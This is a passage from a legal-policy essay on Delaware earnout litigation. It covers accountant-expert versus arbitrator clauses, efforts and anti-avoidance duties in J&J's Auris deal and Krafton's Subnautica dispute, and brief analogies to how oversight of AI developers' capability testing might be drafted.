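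The contract sent such disputes to the accounting firm Ernst & Young, "acting as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". The seller wanted to show the firm the term sheets from the negotiations, which it thought supported its reading of the deal. When Informa objected, the seller argued that Ernst & Young should decide for itself what to read, as an arbitrator normally may.

Laster held that the rule about arbitrators did not apply, because the parties had asked for an expert. The court therefore had to decide what the expert could read, and the contract ruled out "usage, custom or other extrinsic factors". Ernst & Young could consult tax statutes, court decisions and official guidance, but not the term sheets. The parties needed a lawsuit just to settle what evidence the accountants could use before work on the tax question could start.

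For contracts that don't label the accountant's role clearly, Laster endorsed a New York City Bar committee's test, which is based on the kind and extent of authority the parties gave the accountant. According to a survey quoted in the opinion, twenty-four states distinguished experts from arbitrators, twenty-two had lost the distinction, and four were unclear. A drafter who writes "expert" therefore needs to check which state's law governs the contract.

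The industrial cleaning contract had no label. Kevin Sapp and Jamie Hopper sold their two companies in 2016 for $12 million at closing plus later payments, including an earnout of up to $15 million over three years. The buyer reported that the business had missed its EBITDA target every year. The sellers sued, alleging that the buyer had deliberately undermined the business. A federal trial judge sent the whole dispute to arbitration in May 2020, and the accountants ruled for the buyer in December 2021.

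The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, threw out that result in July 2023. Judge Ambro found no sign that the parties had agreed to arbitrate. A formal objection could only concern arithmetic or whether the buyer had prepared its statement as the contract required. The accountants had only thirty days, too few for a broad investigation, and no rules for gathering evidence or holding a hearing. Another clause sent disputes in general to mediation and then to court, which would have made little sense if the accountants could decide everything.

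The trial judge had relied partly on the earnout clause's use of "notice of disagreement" in lower case. The contract defined the capitalized term narrowly, and the judge took the lower-case version to mean a notice about anything. Ambro treated the lower case as a typing slip. Such slips are easy to make because drafters often write one accounting procedure for a contract and refer back to it from other clauses. Delta Data's contract sent any dispute about the earnout to a procedure for checking line items in the closing accounts. Winston held that the procedure could not handle a claim that the buyer had avoided collecting a payment, however broad the cross-reference looked.

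### Three rulings from 2026

The Kixeye, Webata and ControlByNet contracts all sent earnout disputes to an accountant. (Second Run, formerly Webata, sold its e-commerce software to 1WorldSync in 2023.) The judges reached different results, mostly because of a few words in the contracts.

| Sale | Words describing the accountant's task | What the parties disputed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kixeye | "shall determine the actual Earnout Amount" | Whether the buyer cut marketing in bad faith | The accountant |
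| Webata | Objections to "calculations"; "no other matters" | Whether certain sales count as recurring revenue | The court |
| ControlByNet | "items of disagreement related to the Earnout Payment"; answer "deemed to be an arbitration award" | The measuring period, access to records, and the buyer's conduct | The court, after which the accountant calculates |

Another clause in the Kixeye case required Stillfront to pay the full $30 million if it acted in bad faith to reduce the earnout, unless it could prove, in the same accounting procedure, that a smaller sum would have been due anyway. A finding of bad faith would therefore change the figure the accountant had to determine. Traynor saw no reason to separate the amount from the explanation of why the buyer's figure was wrong.

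Fortis had also weakened its own position. The contract called the accounting firm the "Arbitrator", and Fortis's lawyer told the trial court there was "no dispute" that the parties had agreed to arbitrate something. On appeal Fortis argued that the firm was only an expert, but Traynor held it to its earlier statement. *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2026) says the court decided that the clause called for arbitration, but the ruling is narrower than that. Traynor called the clause in Sapp's contract "remarkably similar", and Sapp won. Laster later wrote that it is still an open question whether the link between bad faith and the full payment would have been enough without Fortis's concession.

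An accountant therefore decided whether a company had acted in bad faith, which is a question about motive. The parties had chosen Jeffrey Katz of the accounting firm BDO. He held a full-day hearing without witness testimony, found insufficient evidence of bad faith, and left Stillfront's calculation unchanged. A judge might well have reached the same conclusion, but would probably have wanted to hear from the people who cut the marketing budget.

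After selling its assets, Webata could earn a dollar for each dollar of growth in annual recurring revenue, up to $4.782 million. Webata says that 1WorldSync confirmed growth worth $1,363,682 and then refused to pay. 1WorldSync argued that sales of the software as an add-on, or as part of a "freemium" package, should count at a discount or not at all. Miller concluded that this was not a question of calculation, so an accountant with authority over calculations could not settle it. The definition of recurring revenue neither distinguished between kinds of sale nor ruled out doing so, and both readings were reasonable.

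In the ControlByNet case, the buyer relied on the phrase "deemed to be an arbitration award". Laster gave the phrase some weight, but not enough to make the process an arbitration. The parties had picked an accountant, named no arbitration body or rules, provided for no hearing, and confined the answer to the range between their own figures. The contract also made the earnout section the parties' "sole recourse", but that section included promises about conduct and records that an accountant had no power to enforce, whether by ordering the buyer to hand over documents or by awarding damages for sidelining the company's founder.

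In March, another judge took the same approach to labels, with worse consequences for the parties. Mondaq's *Calling Your Accountant an Arbitrator Doesn't Make It So* describes a case in which both sides asked the Court of Chancery to rule on a price adjustment. The court has statutory power to deal with arbitrations, but Vice Chancellor Will concluded that the accountant was an expert, despite being called an arbitrator. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, although neither side had raised the point.

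Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces the Importance of Precision in Drafting ADR Provisions* (2026) recommends that drafters identify the decision-maker, the types of dispute that go to it, and how far its authority extends. The advice is sound, but the boundary between the decision-maker's authority and the court's is hard to put into words. Laster allowed the ControlByNet accountant to interpret terms closely tied to the calculation and to decide whether the buyer had properly excluded particular revenue. In the Webata case, Miller kept a dispute about excluded revenue for the court. The rulings are compatible because the Webata parties disagreed only about what the definition meant. But a buyer that leaves out a group of sales can usually describe its decision as either accounting or interpretation, and will choose the description that sends the dispute to the forum it prefers.

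Almost any AI capability threshold would have this problem. Suppose a policy applies to models that give "significant" help to a novice building a weapon, and an outside laboratory finds that novices' success rate is 10 percent without the model and 25 percent with it. Unless the policy also states how large an increase is significant, this result doesn't determine whether the model crossed the threshold.

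### What the accountant settles

Within its limits, an accountant's finding is hard to overturn. In *AM Buyer v. Argosy*, the Delaware Supreme Court (2025) upheld a finding that the sellers had earned their maximum earnout, even though the accountant had apparently confused two invoices. The mistake was not a "manifest" error, because the correct calculation would have led to the same payment. Parties can get a quick and final answer about numbers if they accept that it may contain mistakes.

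Court opinions probably make the procedure look worse than it is, because no judge writes about it when an accountant settles a disagreement about deferred revenue and the buyer pays. The law firm Wachtell Lipton calls these arrangements efficient in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Decision Drawing Line Between Expert and Arbitrator* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), and says they end up in court over the recurring question of how much the accountant can decide. Without figures on the disputes that accountants resolve privately, nobody can say how often the procedure fails.

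The ControlByNet case shows that a clear measurement rule can resolve part of a dispute early. The seller wanted to count recurring revenue from the closing in August 2022 onwards, but the contract defined it over the twelve months to the end of 2023. Laster rejected the seller's reading at the first stage of the case, without any evidence from witnesses, so the accountant will start from a fixed period.

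### Access to records

Neither the accountant nor the seller can check a calculation without the buyer's records. ControlByNet's target was $2.6 million in recurring revenue, and the buyer reported $2,436,639. The seller obtained documents for a sample of eleven customer accounts and says it found at least $215,000 that the buyer had left out, which would bring the total to at least $2,651,639, above the target. The buyer conceded only $34,136, which would leave revenue $129,225 short.

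The contract gave the seller the records used in the calculation, and any others "reasonably necessary to verify" a payment. The seller asked for eleven categories of records. The buyer produced about 500 documents, said it had nothing in four categories, and refused to hand over emails in three others. It argued for the limits courts used to apply when shareholders asked to inspect a company's records, which generally allowed only formal documents. Laster refused to apply those limits to a right the seller had bargained for. But the phrase "records and work papers" suggested a right to check the figures, not to search generally for evidence of motive. The parties will have to argue about individual documents later.

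Kixeye's former owners had thirty days to object, and any item they failed to list became final. Fortis complained that it needed the records before that deadline, since anything it found later would come too late. Traynor treated the complaint as part of deciding what information to consider, which he left to the accountant. BDO ordered Stillfront to produce documents, and Stillfront handed over more than 10,000 pages, but that was after the deadline for objections. A better clause would start the thirty days only once the buyer had supplied a specified set of records.

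The ControlByNet seller had a stronger contractual right but faced a longer delay in using it. It asked for the records in March 2024, and in August 2026 a judge ruled that its claim to them could go ahead. Such a delay would be tolerable in a dispute about money, because a court can add interest, but much less so if the records were test results for an AI model already in public use.

### Independence

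Sapp's contract named Ernst & Young, but the firm turned out to have a conflict of interest, and the parties had to vet several others before they agreed on a replacement. Kixeye's contract avoided this by naming no firm and instead having the two sides agree on an accounting firm that had no "material relationship" with Stillfront, Fortis or Kixeye.

They chose BDO, which ruled for Stillfront. Fortis then discovered that BDO had been in contact with Stillfront's lawyers, DLA Piper. Shortly after BDO took on the Kixeye dispute, DLA Piper had tried to hire BDO for an unrelated matter. Katz was copied on the twelve emails, and nothing came of the proposal. DLA Piper had also disclosed in a bankruptcy case that it represented an affiliate of BDO. Fortis asked the court to set the decision aside and submitted an affidavit from an accounting expert who said that BDO had broken its profession's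 disclosure rules.

Traynor refused, because a court will overturn an arbitrator's decision for bias only if the arbitrator concealed a substantial relationship that a reasonable person would find "powerfully suggestive of bias". An earlier Delaware case met that standard because the same lawyer was representing the arbitrator in one lawsuit and a party in the arbitration. Emails about a job that never materialised fell far short of it. The trial court had also observed that BDO, DLA Piper and Fortis were all regularly involved in this kind of dispute, and BDO had reserved the right in its engagement letter to take other work and disclaimed any duty to keep monitoring for conflicts.

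The ruling is legally defensible, but the drafters could have extended their test for independence to the law firms. The test covered only the buyer, the stockholders' representative and the company. Lawyers often decide which accountants to hire, so an accountant who wants future work has more reason to please a large law firm than a buyer they may never work for again.

The choice between an expert and an arbitrator also matters when a party alleges bias, as Sapp and Hopper did against their accountants. Their accusation relied on the federal arbitration statute, which may not apply to experts, so Ambro did not rule on it. A seller who persuades a court that the accountant is only an expert keeps its legal claims in court, but may lose the usual ground for challenging a biased finding. Drafters who want an expert should therefore write their own rules on conflicts. These rules should cover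 the parties' lawyers as well as the parties, require the expert to disclose new work, and provide a way to replace the expert before the decision. They would matter even more for an expert panel on artificial general intelligence, or for the external reviewers of AI risk reports, because few people can judge a frontier model and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to.

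## The case for broad duties of conduct

Because the buyer owns the business, it can avoid paying an earnout by cutting the budget or moving the best engineers to another project until the deadline passes. It doesn't have to dispute the definition of the milestone or the accountant's figures. Lawyers who favour broad duties of conduct think that no drafter can list every way a buyer could avoid paying. They want the buyer to promise to make a reasonable effort to reach the milestone and to do nothing for the purpose of avoiding payment.

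Both promises are vague, but vague terms are common in contracts. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, searched a University of Missouri database of 24,965 contracts and found "best efforts" clauses in about 17 percent of them and "reasonable" in more than half. Economists had long assumed that sensible parties would avoid such terms, because a court can't observe how hard somebody worked.

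### Why parties might choose vague words

Scott and Triantis explain this by dividing a contract's cost into two stages. The parties pay lawyers at the front end to foresee problems and write terms for them, and they pay at the back end to enforce those terms. A precise term costs more to write than a vague one but less to enforce. The parties pay for precision whatever happens, but they pay for a lawsuit only if something goes wrong and they fail to settle.

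Suppose a seller can think of twenty ways for the buyer to undermine a milestone, and each takes $50,000 of lawyers' time to rule out. The full list costs $1 million. A single promise of reasonable efforts costs $50,000 to negotiate, but carries a 10 percent chance of a $5 million lawsuit. Its expected cost is $50,000 + 0.1 × $5 million, or $550,000, so the vague promise is cheaper. It stops being cheaper once the chance of a lawsuit passes 19 percent. (This assumes that the list is complete and never leads to a lawsuit itself, which flatters the list.)

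A judge also knows what happened after the contract was signed, which the drafters could not. If a contract calls for a widget that weighs ten pounds, the judge only has to decide what it weighed. A term like "merchantable quality" lets the judge use hindsight to decide first whether weight matters. Scott and Triantis think parties should prefer exact terms when they know more at signing than a judge could learn later, and vague terms when the right measure depends on future events.

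Their example of an exact term that failed comes from a jet fuel contract between Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil. The contract tied the price to a published listing for one type of crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation caused the listing to drift from the market price, and the court declined to choose a substitute. The parties could have avoided the problem by adding "any other appropriate index" to the contract.

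Vague terms are also harder to game. A baseball player paid for each home run would try for home runs even when the team needed something else. Bonuses more often depend on overall judgements, such as selection for the All-Star team. Similarly, a buyer that doesn't know which evidence a judge will consider important has reason to do the whole job properly. Scott and Triantis acknowledge the risk that a party will do little and later propose whatever measure makes its efforts look best. They reply that the other side can propose measures too, and that judges have no general reason to prefer the first party's choice.

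In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, Choi and Triantis (2010) go further, arguing that the expense of a lawsuit can be useful in itself. They study clauses that let a buyer abandon a purchase before closing if the company's condition has materially worsened. Commentators often urge drafters to replace these clauses with a numerical threshold, such as a specified fall in revenue. A threshold is cheap to check but sometimes misrepresents the company's real condition. Because a lawsuit is expensive, a seller has reason to sue only if it knows the evidence supports its case.

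The cost of suing can screen out weak claims. Suppose $10 million is at stake and a lawsuit costs the claimant $2 million. A claimant with a good case has a 70 percent chance of winning, so suing is worth $7 million minus $2 million, or $5 million. A claimant with a bad case has a 15 percent chance, so it would lose $500,000 on average by suing and has reason not to. If the lawsuit cost only $500,000, both would sue, and if it cost $8 million, neither would. The screen therefore works only if the cost of litigation falls within a certain range relative to the stakes.

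This argument fits earnouts less well than the clauses Choi and Triantis had in mind. Until closing, the seller runs the company and knows its condition. The buyer then takes over, and the former owners may not know how strong their case is until they have paid for much of the lawsuit.

Negotiators may not think in these terms, either. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, observes that practising lawyers hardly know the theory, and criticises the theory for ignoring how negotiations usually go. Many efforts clauses are probably vague because the two sides could not agree on anything more definite. The theory still helps explain what a vague clause can do, whatever the reasons for writing it.

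### What Johnson & Johnson promised

The best test of such a clause so far is J&J's purchase of Auris. J&J made surgical instruments, but hospitals that bought the market-leading da Vinci robot bought instruments from its manufacturer instead. J&J had been developing its own robot, Verb, in a joint venture with an Alphabet subsidiary, but by 2018 the project was well behind schedule. Auris had two robots. Monarch guided a thin scope into the lungs and was already on sale, while iPlatform, a six-armed system for the operating room, was still in development.

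Auris was reluctant to sell because it feared that J&J would treat iPlatform as a rival to Verb. J&J's negotiators assured it that the robots would be priority programmes with J&J's full resources behind them, and Auris insisted on putting this in the contract. J&J promised that, for the eight regulatory milestones, it would treat the robots like its own priority devices of similar potential at a similar stage. In setting its level of effort, J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, competition, the difficulty of approval and expected profit.

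Auris also obtained an anti-avoidance clause that barred J&J from acting with the intention of avoiding an earnout payment and from basing any action on what the payments would cost.

J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion. The table shows the result for each milestone, with figures from LeGrow's opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court.

| Milestone | Payment ($m) | Deadline (end of) | Result in court | Damages ($m) |
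|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPlatform, first general surgery approval (Milestone 1) | 400 | 2021 | Trial award of $300m reversed | 0 |
| iPlatform, four further groups of procedures | 4 × 150 | 2023 | J&J broke its efforts promise | 480 |
| Either robot, a procedure in the digestive tract | 150 | 2023 | J&J broke its efforts promise | 120 |
| Monarch, urinary tract procedures | 100 | 2020 | J&J's efforts were reasonable | 0 |
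| Monarch, destroying soft tissue | 100 | 2022 | Efforts reasonable, but J&J had obtained the term by fraud | 60.9 |
| Two targets for robot sales | 2 × 500 | 2022 and 2024 | J&J broke the anti-avoidance clause, but Fortis could not prove that this caused the shortfall | 0 |

### How J&J treated iPlatform

Within days of closing in April 2019, J&J began Project Manhattan, a contest between two robots, iPlatform and Verb. Over 25 days, eight surgeons were to carry out seven procedures with each robot. The procedures were much harder than those Auris had planned to use for Milestone 1, and iPlatform was still an early prototype. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to make quick fixes to it for the contest. Both robots completed every procedure and J&J judged iPlatform better, but the fixes had set back its development.

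J&J then combined the two projects. It moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team, and within a year every engineer in iPlatform's original clinical engineering group had left. J&J itself forecast that the combination would delay the launch by a year. J&J also dropped Auris's plan to seek approval for a basic robot first and add harder procedures later. It wanted to start with gastric bypass surgery, because a more capable robot would compete better with da Vinci. Auris had considered gastric bypass before the sale and decided that it could not be achieved by 2021.

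In August 2019 the FDA announced that new surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use 510(k) clearance, the only route that the milestones mentioned. They would need a different route, possibly De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with no suitable equivalent on the market and usually requires more evidence. In January 2020 the FDA confirmed that iPlatform could use De Novo. J&J's regulatory staff expected the switch to add about sixty days, and Auris had left five months to spare in the schedule for Milestone 1.

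Even so, in April 2020 J&J wrote down the value of all the milestones to zero, citing the FDA's decision, and recorded a gain of about $984 million. It told Auris employees that the milestones had been "canceled" and replaced their milestone bonuses with a single bonus with a later deadline. By the end of 2021 it had shelved iPlatform without submitting it for approval.

Even an exact definition of regulatory approval would not have prohibited a contest between two robots. A drafter might have thought to forbid selling iPlatform or closing the project, but probably not testing it too hard or adding 200 people to the team. The efforts clause covered all of this because it required J&J to treat iPlatform as it treated its priority devices. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, who tried the case, found that the only comparable device was Velys, J&J's robot for orthopaedic surgery. J&J had not put Velys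 through a contest, merged it with another product, given up its strategy of starting simple, or taken away its staff's incentives. Will held that Project Manhattan alone breached the clause.

J&J did not challenge these findings on appeal. It argued that the ten factors entitled it to make ordinary business decisions, including ones based on profit. LeGrow held that the factors allowed J&J to choose between reasonable ways of reaching the milestones, but not to put other aims ahead of them. Otherwise J&J could have justified almost anything by citing one of the factors, and the word "priority" would have meant nothing.

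The factors did help J&J with Monarch, which shows that a broad duty need not turn every mistake into a breach. To reach the soft tissue milestone, J&J needed approval to use one of its existing instruments in the lungs. It spent a long time trying to persuade the FDA that another clinical trial was unnecessary, but it failed and missed the deadline. Fortis said J&J should have started the trial at once. Will thought J&J's approach was flawed in hindsight but reasonable, since J&J had been trying to reach the milestone.

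### Why Auris lost the first milestone and won the later ones

Will had used the implied covenant to treat De Novo approval as equivalent to 510(k) clearance for Milestone 1. LeGrow reversed this, partly because the contract named 510(k) in every regulatory milestone although De Novo review already existed, and because it warned that FDA developments could affect the payments. In the closest older case, a partner in a mobile phone business had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service". Regulators later created a new class of wireless licence, and the Delaware Supreme Court refused to extend the promise to it, even though nobody could have named that licence at signing.

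LeGrow also thought the change was foreseeable. In October 2018, four months before signing, the FDA had told Auris that 510(k) might be unavailable for iPlatform, and in November it announced plans to modernise the whole 510(k) system. Fortis argued that everyone had regarded 510(k) as the only logical route, but LeGrow answered that this showed the change was unlikely, not that it was unforeseeable.

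That test is hard for sellers to pass. After the November announcement, Auris asked the FDA again and was told that 510(k) would still be appropriate. Auris still bore the risk that the answer would change, so a Delaware court will fill very few gaps for experienced companies. Holmes, Halper and colleagues, in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, therefore advise drafters to provide even for unlikely events and to include alternative or successor routes in the definition. DealLawyers.com's *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) recommends considering what happens if a regulator eliminates, replaces or modifies the approval. Scott and Triantis had suggested much the same for the jet fuel contract twenty years earlier.

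The later milestones also required 510(k) clearance, but the FDA had closed that route only for iPlatform's first use. Once a robot has De Novo approval for one procedure, its maker can cite it as the existing equivalent when seeking 510(k) clearance for other procedures. J&J therefore still had to make priority efforts towards the later milestones, including seeking De Novo approval as a first step.

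J&J therefore had no duty to seek De Novo approval for the sake of Milestone 1, and would not have owed the $400 million if it had obtained it, yet it did have a duty to seek the same approval for the later milestones. The exact wording of Milestone 1 failed when the FDA changed its rules, but the vague duty still applied without being rewritten.

J&J also disputed the damages. It said that at best half of De Novo applications succeed, against about 85 percent of those for 510(k) clearance, so the later milestones had become much less likely. LeGrow accepted Will's finding that the general figures did not apply to iPlatform, because the FDA had already demanded clinical data from it under the 510(k) route. The damages therefore kept the odds that the parties had estimated at the time of the merger, which were 75 percent for Milestone 1 and 80 percent for the five others:

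0.75 × $400 million + 0.80 × (5 × $150 million) = $300 million + $600 million

The reversal removed the first $300 million. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues also give this figure in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The $600 million remained, along with $60.9 million for fraud. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, reports a final judgment of about $811 million on 26 January 2026 and calls it Delaware's largest earnout damages award. The remaining $150 million or so appears to be interest.

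### The fraud over the Monarch milestone

The fraud concerned what J&J said before the contract existed. In December 2018 a patient died weeks after treatment in J&J's study of the lung instrument, and the FDA opened an investigation. J&J's deal team received a briefing on 14 January 2019. Ten days later J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, told Auris's founder, Frederic Moll, by phone that the soft tissue milestone was so certain that J&J regarded its $100 million as effectively an upfront payment. Gorsky did not mention the death or the investigation, and Auris learned of them only after the sale closed.

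J&J pointed to internal estimates that still gave the milestone an 85 percent chance. LeGrow held that J&J could still be liable for fraud even if it believed what it said, because reckless indifference to the truth is enough. J&J also cited a clause that limited the parties to certain remedies after closing. The clause did not bar the fraud claim because Delaware lets a party sue over statements outside the contract unless that party has unmistakably said it isn't relying on them, and only J&J had said so.

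Neither an efforts promise nor an anti-avoidance clause would have helped Auris here, because the dishonesty came before the deal. A party estimating how likely a trigger is to be met needs any unfavorable information the other side has, and a duty that begins at closing is too late to require its disclosure.

### The buyer's own practice or the industry's

J&J's promise was inward-facing. An outward-facing clause, which measures the buyer against similar companies, can work well when the buyer has close peers. Scott and Triantis discuss the brewer Falstaff, which bought the business of its rival Ballantine. Falstaff agreed to pay 50 cents on every barrel sold over six years and to use its best efforts to keep sales high. The royalty made each Ballantine barrel less profitable, so Falstaff had reason to neglect the brand. When the seller sued, the judge compared Ballantine's sales with those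 of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of roughly similar size in the same area.

In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, the sellers had no such neighbours to point to. Cephalon had bought Ception for its antibody drug, reslizumab, and promised further payments if the drug won approval for two conditions. It won approval for one, a form of asthma. The other was eosinophilic oesophagitis, in which white blood cells inflame the gullet. In a trial on children, the drug reduced the number of these cells but relieved symptoms no better than a placebo, and Cephalon eventually gave up on that use.

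Ception's former owners sued in 2018. Their contract compared Cephalon with a company with substantially the same resources and expertise, so they pointed to other companies developing drugs for the disease. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock ruled for the buyer in 2024. The other companies had different drugs with different prospects, so their choices showed little about what a similar company would have done with reslizumab, given its disappointing results. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in January 2025.

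Outward-facing clauses do not always favour buyers. Alexion lost under one when it ended its antibody programme. Cephalon also had a better reason to stop than J&J did, and might well have won under either kind of clause. But the judges had very different evidence to work with, since Glasscock had to imagine a hypothetical company, while Will could look up what J&J had done with Velys.

An inward-facing clause protects the seller only if the buyer has a comparable product and treats it well. J&J's contract never defined a priority device, and if J&J had neglected Velys too, Auris would have had little to complain about. Buyers will also draft more carefully now. Holmes and colleagues suggest that a buyer that wants to depart from its usual practice should say so in the efforts promise instead of relying on a separate list of factors.

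The inward-facing standard seems the better starting point for an AI developer's duty to look for dangerous capabilities. Nobody else has the same model, but the developer has detailed records of how it gets good results from that model in coding or other work it sells. It could promise to use staff, tools and computing power of the same quality to elicit the model's capabilities in safety tests. A reviewer could then compare two budgets inside one company, without deciding how much effort a reasonable developer would make.

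### What an anti-avoidance clause has to prohibit

An efforts promise requires a party to act, while an anti-avoidance clause forbids it from acting for certain reasons. Small differences in wording matter a great deal. The clause in the Qinetiq case barred only actions intended to harm the earnout, and the one in the Astellas contract barred only actions taken in bad faith.

Auris's ban on counting the cost of the payments is easier to break. When J&J was deciding whether to combine the robots, Gorsky asked why the combined project was worth less than the two separate ones. The chief financial officer replied that the model still assumed full payment of the milestones, and that the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". Gorsky approved the plan. Including the savings in the calculation was itself a breach, whatever else J&J wanted. Under Qinetiq's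 wording, J&J could have said that it wanted a better robot and only expected the milestones to fail as a result.

A developer could make a similar promise not to let the cost of safeguards influence how it designs or schedules a capability test. That would be simpler to apply than a ban on bad faith, because the decision-maker would need to find only that cost influenced the decision. The decision-maker would still need evidence of that influence. The finance chief's written answer gave Will that evidence, but executives who have read the opinion will be more careful about what they put in writing.

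Proof of avoidance does not guarantee a remedy either. The court found that J&J had broken the anti-avoidance clause in a way that related to the two sales milestones, together worth $1 billion. Auris's former owners received nothing for them because Fortis could not show with reasonable certainty that J&J would have met the targets without the breach. The efforts promise did not cover sales.

### What it cost to enforce the promise

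Fortis sued in October 2020 and obtained its final judgment more than five years later. The parties exchanged over 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses for 78 days before the trial. The trial took ten days, with 32 witnesses and more than 6,200 exhibits, and Will's opinion ran to 144 pages. Scott and Triantis would count all this as the cost of leaving the contract's details to be settled in litigation. A claim this large justified the expense, but few earnouts are large enough to do so, and a long suit can still fail, as it did for Ception's former owners after seven years in court.

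Auris's owners also came closer than most sellers to knowing whether their case was good, which Choi and Triantis's screen requires of a claimant. Moll took a senior post in J&J's robotics division after the sale, and many Auris employees saw Project Manhattan from the inside.

The damages may also be too small to deter a buyer. Had J&J made a proper effort, it could have expected to pay $600 million (80 percent of $750 million) for the five later iPlatform milestones. After breaking its promise, it owed the same amount, plus interest and its legal costs. If a buyer in that position sees a 50 percent chance of a successful lawsuit, it can expect to pay $300 million before those extras, and it saves the cost of a proper effort. Delaware judges award the value of what the seller lost and no more. This is fair to both sides after the event, but it gives a buyer little reason to keep its promise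 if it doubts that the seller can prove a breach.

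## The view that control and incentives cause the disputes, whatever the wording

Sceptics about drafting think disputes arise because a party that controls an outcome, and has to pay if it occurs, has a reason to prevent it. In their view, definitions, accountants and efforts clauses don't remove that reason, and better wording only changes how the party tries to prevent the outcome. Potenza's former owners say that Astellas kept its trials outside a definition. Kixeye's former owners say that Stillfront cut the marketing budget. J&J made an early prototype compete against another robot. These contracts protected the sellers in different ways, but in each case the buyer ran the business and owed the money.

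This view also explains when disputes start. A buyer can be generous about a milestone that looks out of reach, because it expects to pay nothing. Its motive to interfere is strongest once payment looks likely, so a sceptic would expect relations to break down just as the business begins to do well. This happened at Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*.

### A formula that made sales expensive

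Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds in October 2021 for $500 million upfront and up to $250 million more. The additional payment depended on the studio's revenue in its best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025, a deadline the sellers could extend by six months. Krafton owed nothing on the first $69.8 million of revenue and $3.12 for every dollar after that, up to the $250 million cap (Will, 2026, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*).

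The earnout would reach its $250 million cap at about $150 million of revenue (69.8 + 250 ÷ 3.12, in millions). Between $69.8 million and that point, each extra dollar of revenue brought Krafton at most a dollar and cost it $3.12 in earnout payments. Krafton could keep a dollar that arrived after the deadline, so delaying a game was an obvious way to avoid paying.

In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast the earnout it would owe if the studio released *Subnautica 2* that August. The base case was $191.8 million and the best case $242.2 million. Under the earnout formula, the base case implies revenue of about $131 million over four quarters, so Krafton would have paid the sellers more than the studio took in during that time. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million.

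The sellers had negotiated protection against this. Founders Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire and chief executive Ted Gill kept operational control of the studio, including its budget, staff and launch dates, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which the contract defined narrowly. Krafton also promised not to take any action whose primary business purpose was to deprive the sellers of the earnout.

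### How Krafton took over the studio

Krafton was still supportive in April 2025, when it approved a trailer saying that *Subnautica 2* would go on sale later that year in early access, where players buy an unfinished version and help improve it. Then the forecasts arrived. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, who had led the purchase, thought Krafton had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". On 20 May Kim asked Cleveland whether there was any need to rush the release. A week later some Krafton executives said the game wasn't ready, although the company's creative director favoured releasing it that year.

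Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause probably wouldn't cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then used ChatGPT to draw up a plan to pressure the leaders, and Krafton followed most of it. In June it locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the online shop where the studio planned to sell the game. On 1 July it dismissed all three leaders, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. A new board resolved that the release would need its approval.

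Fortis Advisors sued for the former owners nine days later. By the trial in November, Krafton had dropped its original reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly semi-retired and that all three leaders had taken company data. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had known and accepted that Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on a possible *Subnautica* film and that each founder had cut his salary from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. It could not justify the dismissals on a ground that it had known about and left out of the dismissal letters.

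The copied data was a closer question. Will said McGuire and Cleveland were wrong to copy more than 170,000 files between them. But Krafton had to prove an intentional act of dishonesty, which Will took to mean an aim to deceive. Will found that the three had been trying to protect the studio's work from a takeover.

### Why the judge restored Gill and added 258 days

On 16 March 2026 Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with full control of the studio, including the release date. The contract stated that money could not repair a breach, and it entitled the parties to specific performance, a court order to carry out a promise. Delaware judges respect such a clause unless the other side gives a persuasive reason not to, and Krafton gave none. Will did not order the founders reinstated, because the control right needed only one of the three and Gill had been running the studio. Krafton could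 still choose the board but could not use it to block Gill.

Control of the studio would have been little use without time to sell the game, and the basic earnout period had already ended. Will therefore extended the period by 258 days, the time between Gill's dismissal and the ruling. The deadline moved from 31 December 2025 to 15 September 2026, or to 15 March 2027 if Fortis used its option.

In the Alexion case, Zurn had to estimate the value of chances that the buyer had destroyed. Will could restore the chance because the game still existed and was close to release, so nobody had to guess how many copies it would have sold in 2025. The order did not replace damages, though. Will left for a second phase of the case whether Krafton had broken its anti-avoidance promise and whether it owed money for sales that the studio had lost for good.

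The extension also shows that a court can easily disrupt one part of a measurement rule by changing another. The contract counted only complete calendar quarters, and both original deadlines fell on the last day of a quarter. The new deadlines fall about two weeks before a quarter ends, so the contract, read literally, would exclude all of that quarter's sales.

### The release and the settlement

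Parreno (2026) reports in *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* that Gill and Krafton kept fighting over the early access launch after the order. The game came out in May 2026, nine months later than planned. Krafton's 2025 forecast was based on sales of about 1.67 million copies by the end of that year. *Subnautica 2* sold more than four million in its first week, according to GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 devs win*, and five million in 22 days, according to Inven Global's *KRAFTON Reports 73% Revenue Growth in First Half*.

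The two sides settled on 1 July 2026 and withdrew the lawsuit. They did not publish the terms, but *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled* (Zwiezen, 2026) reports that all current employees will receive bonuses in three annual instalments. Under the original deal, only people who worked at the studio in 2021 would have received a share. Gill agreed to leave and said the team would receive significantly more than the contract specified.

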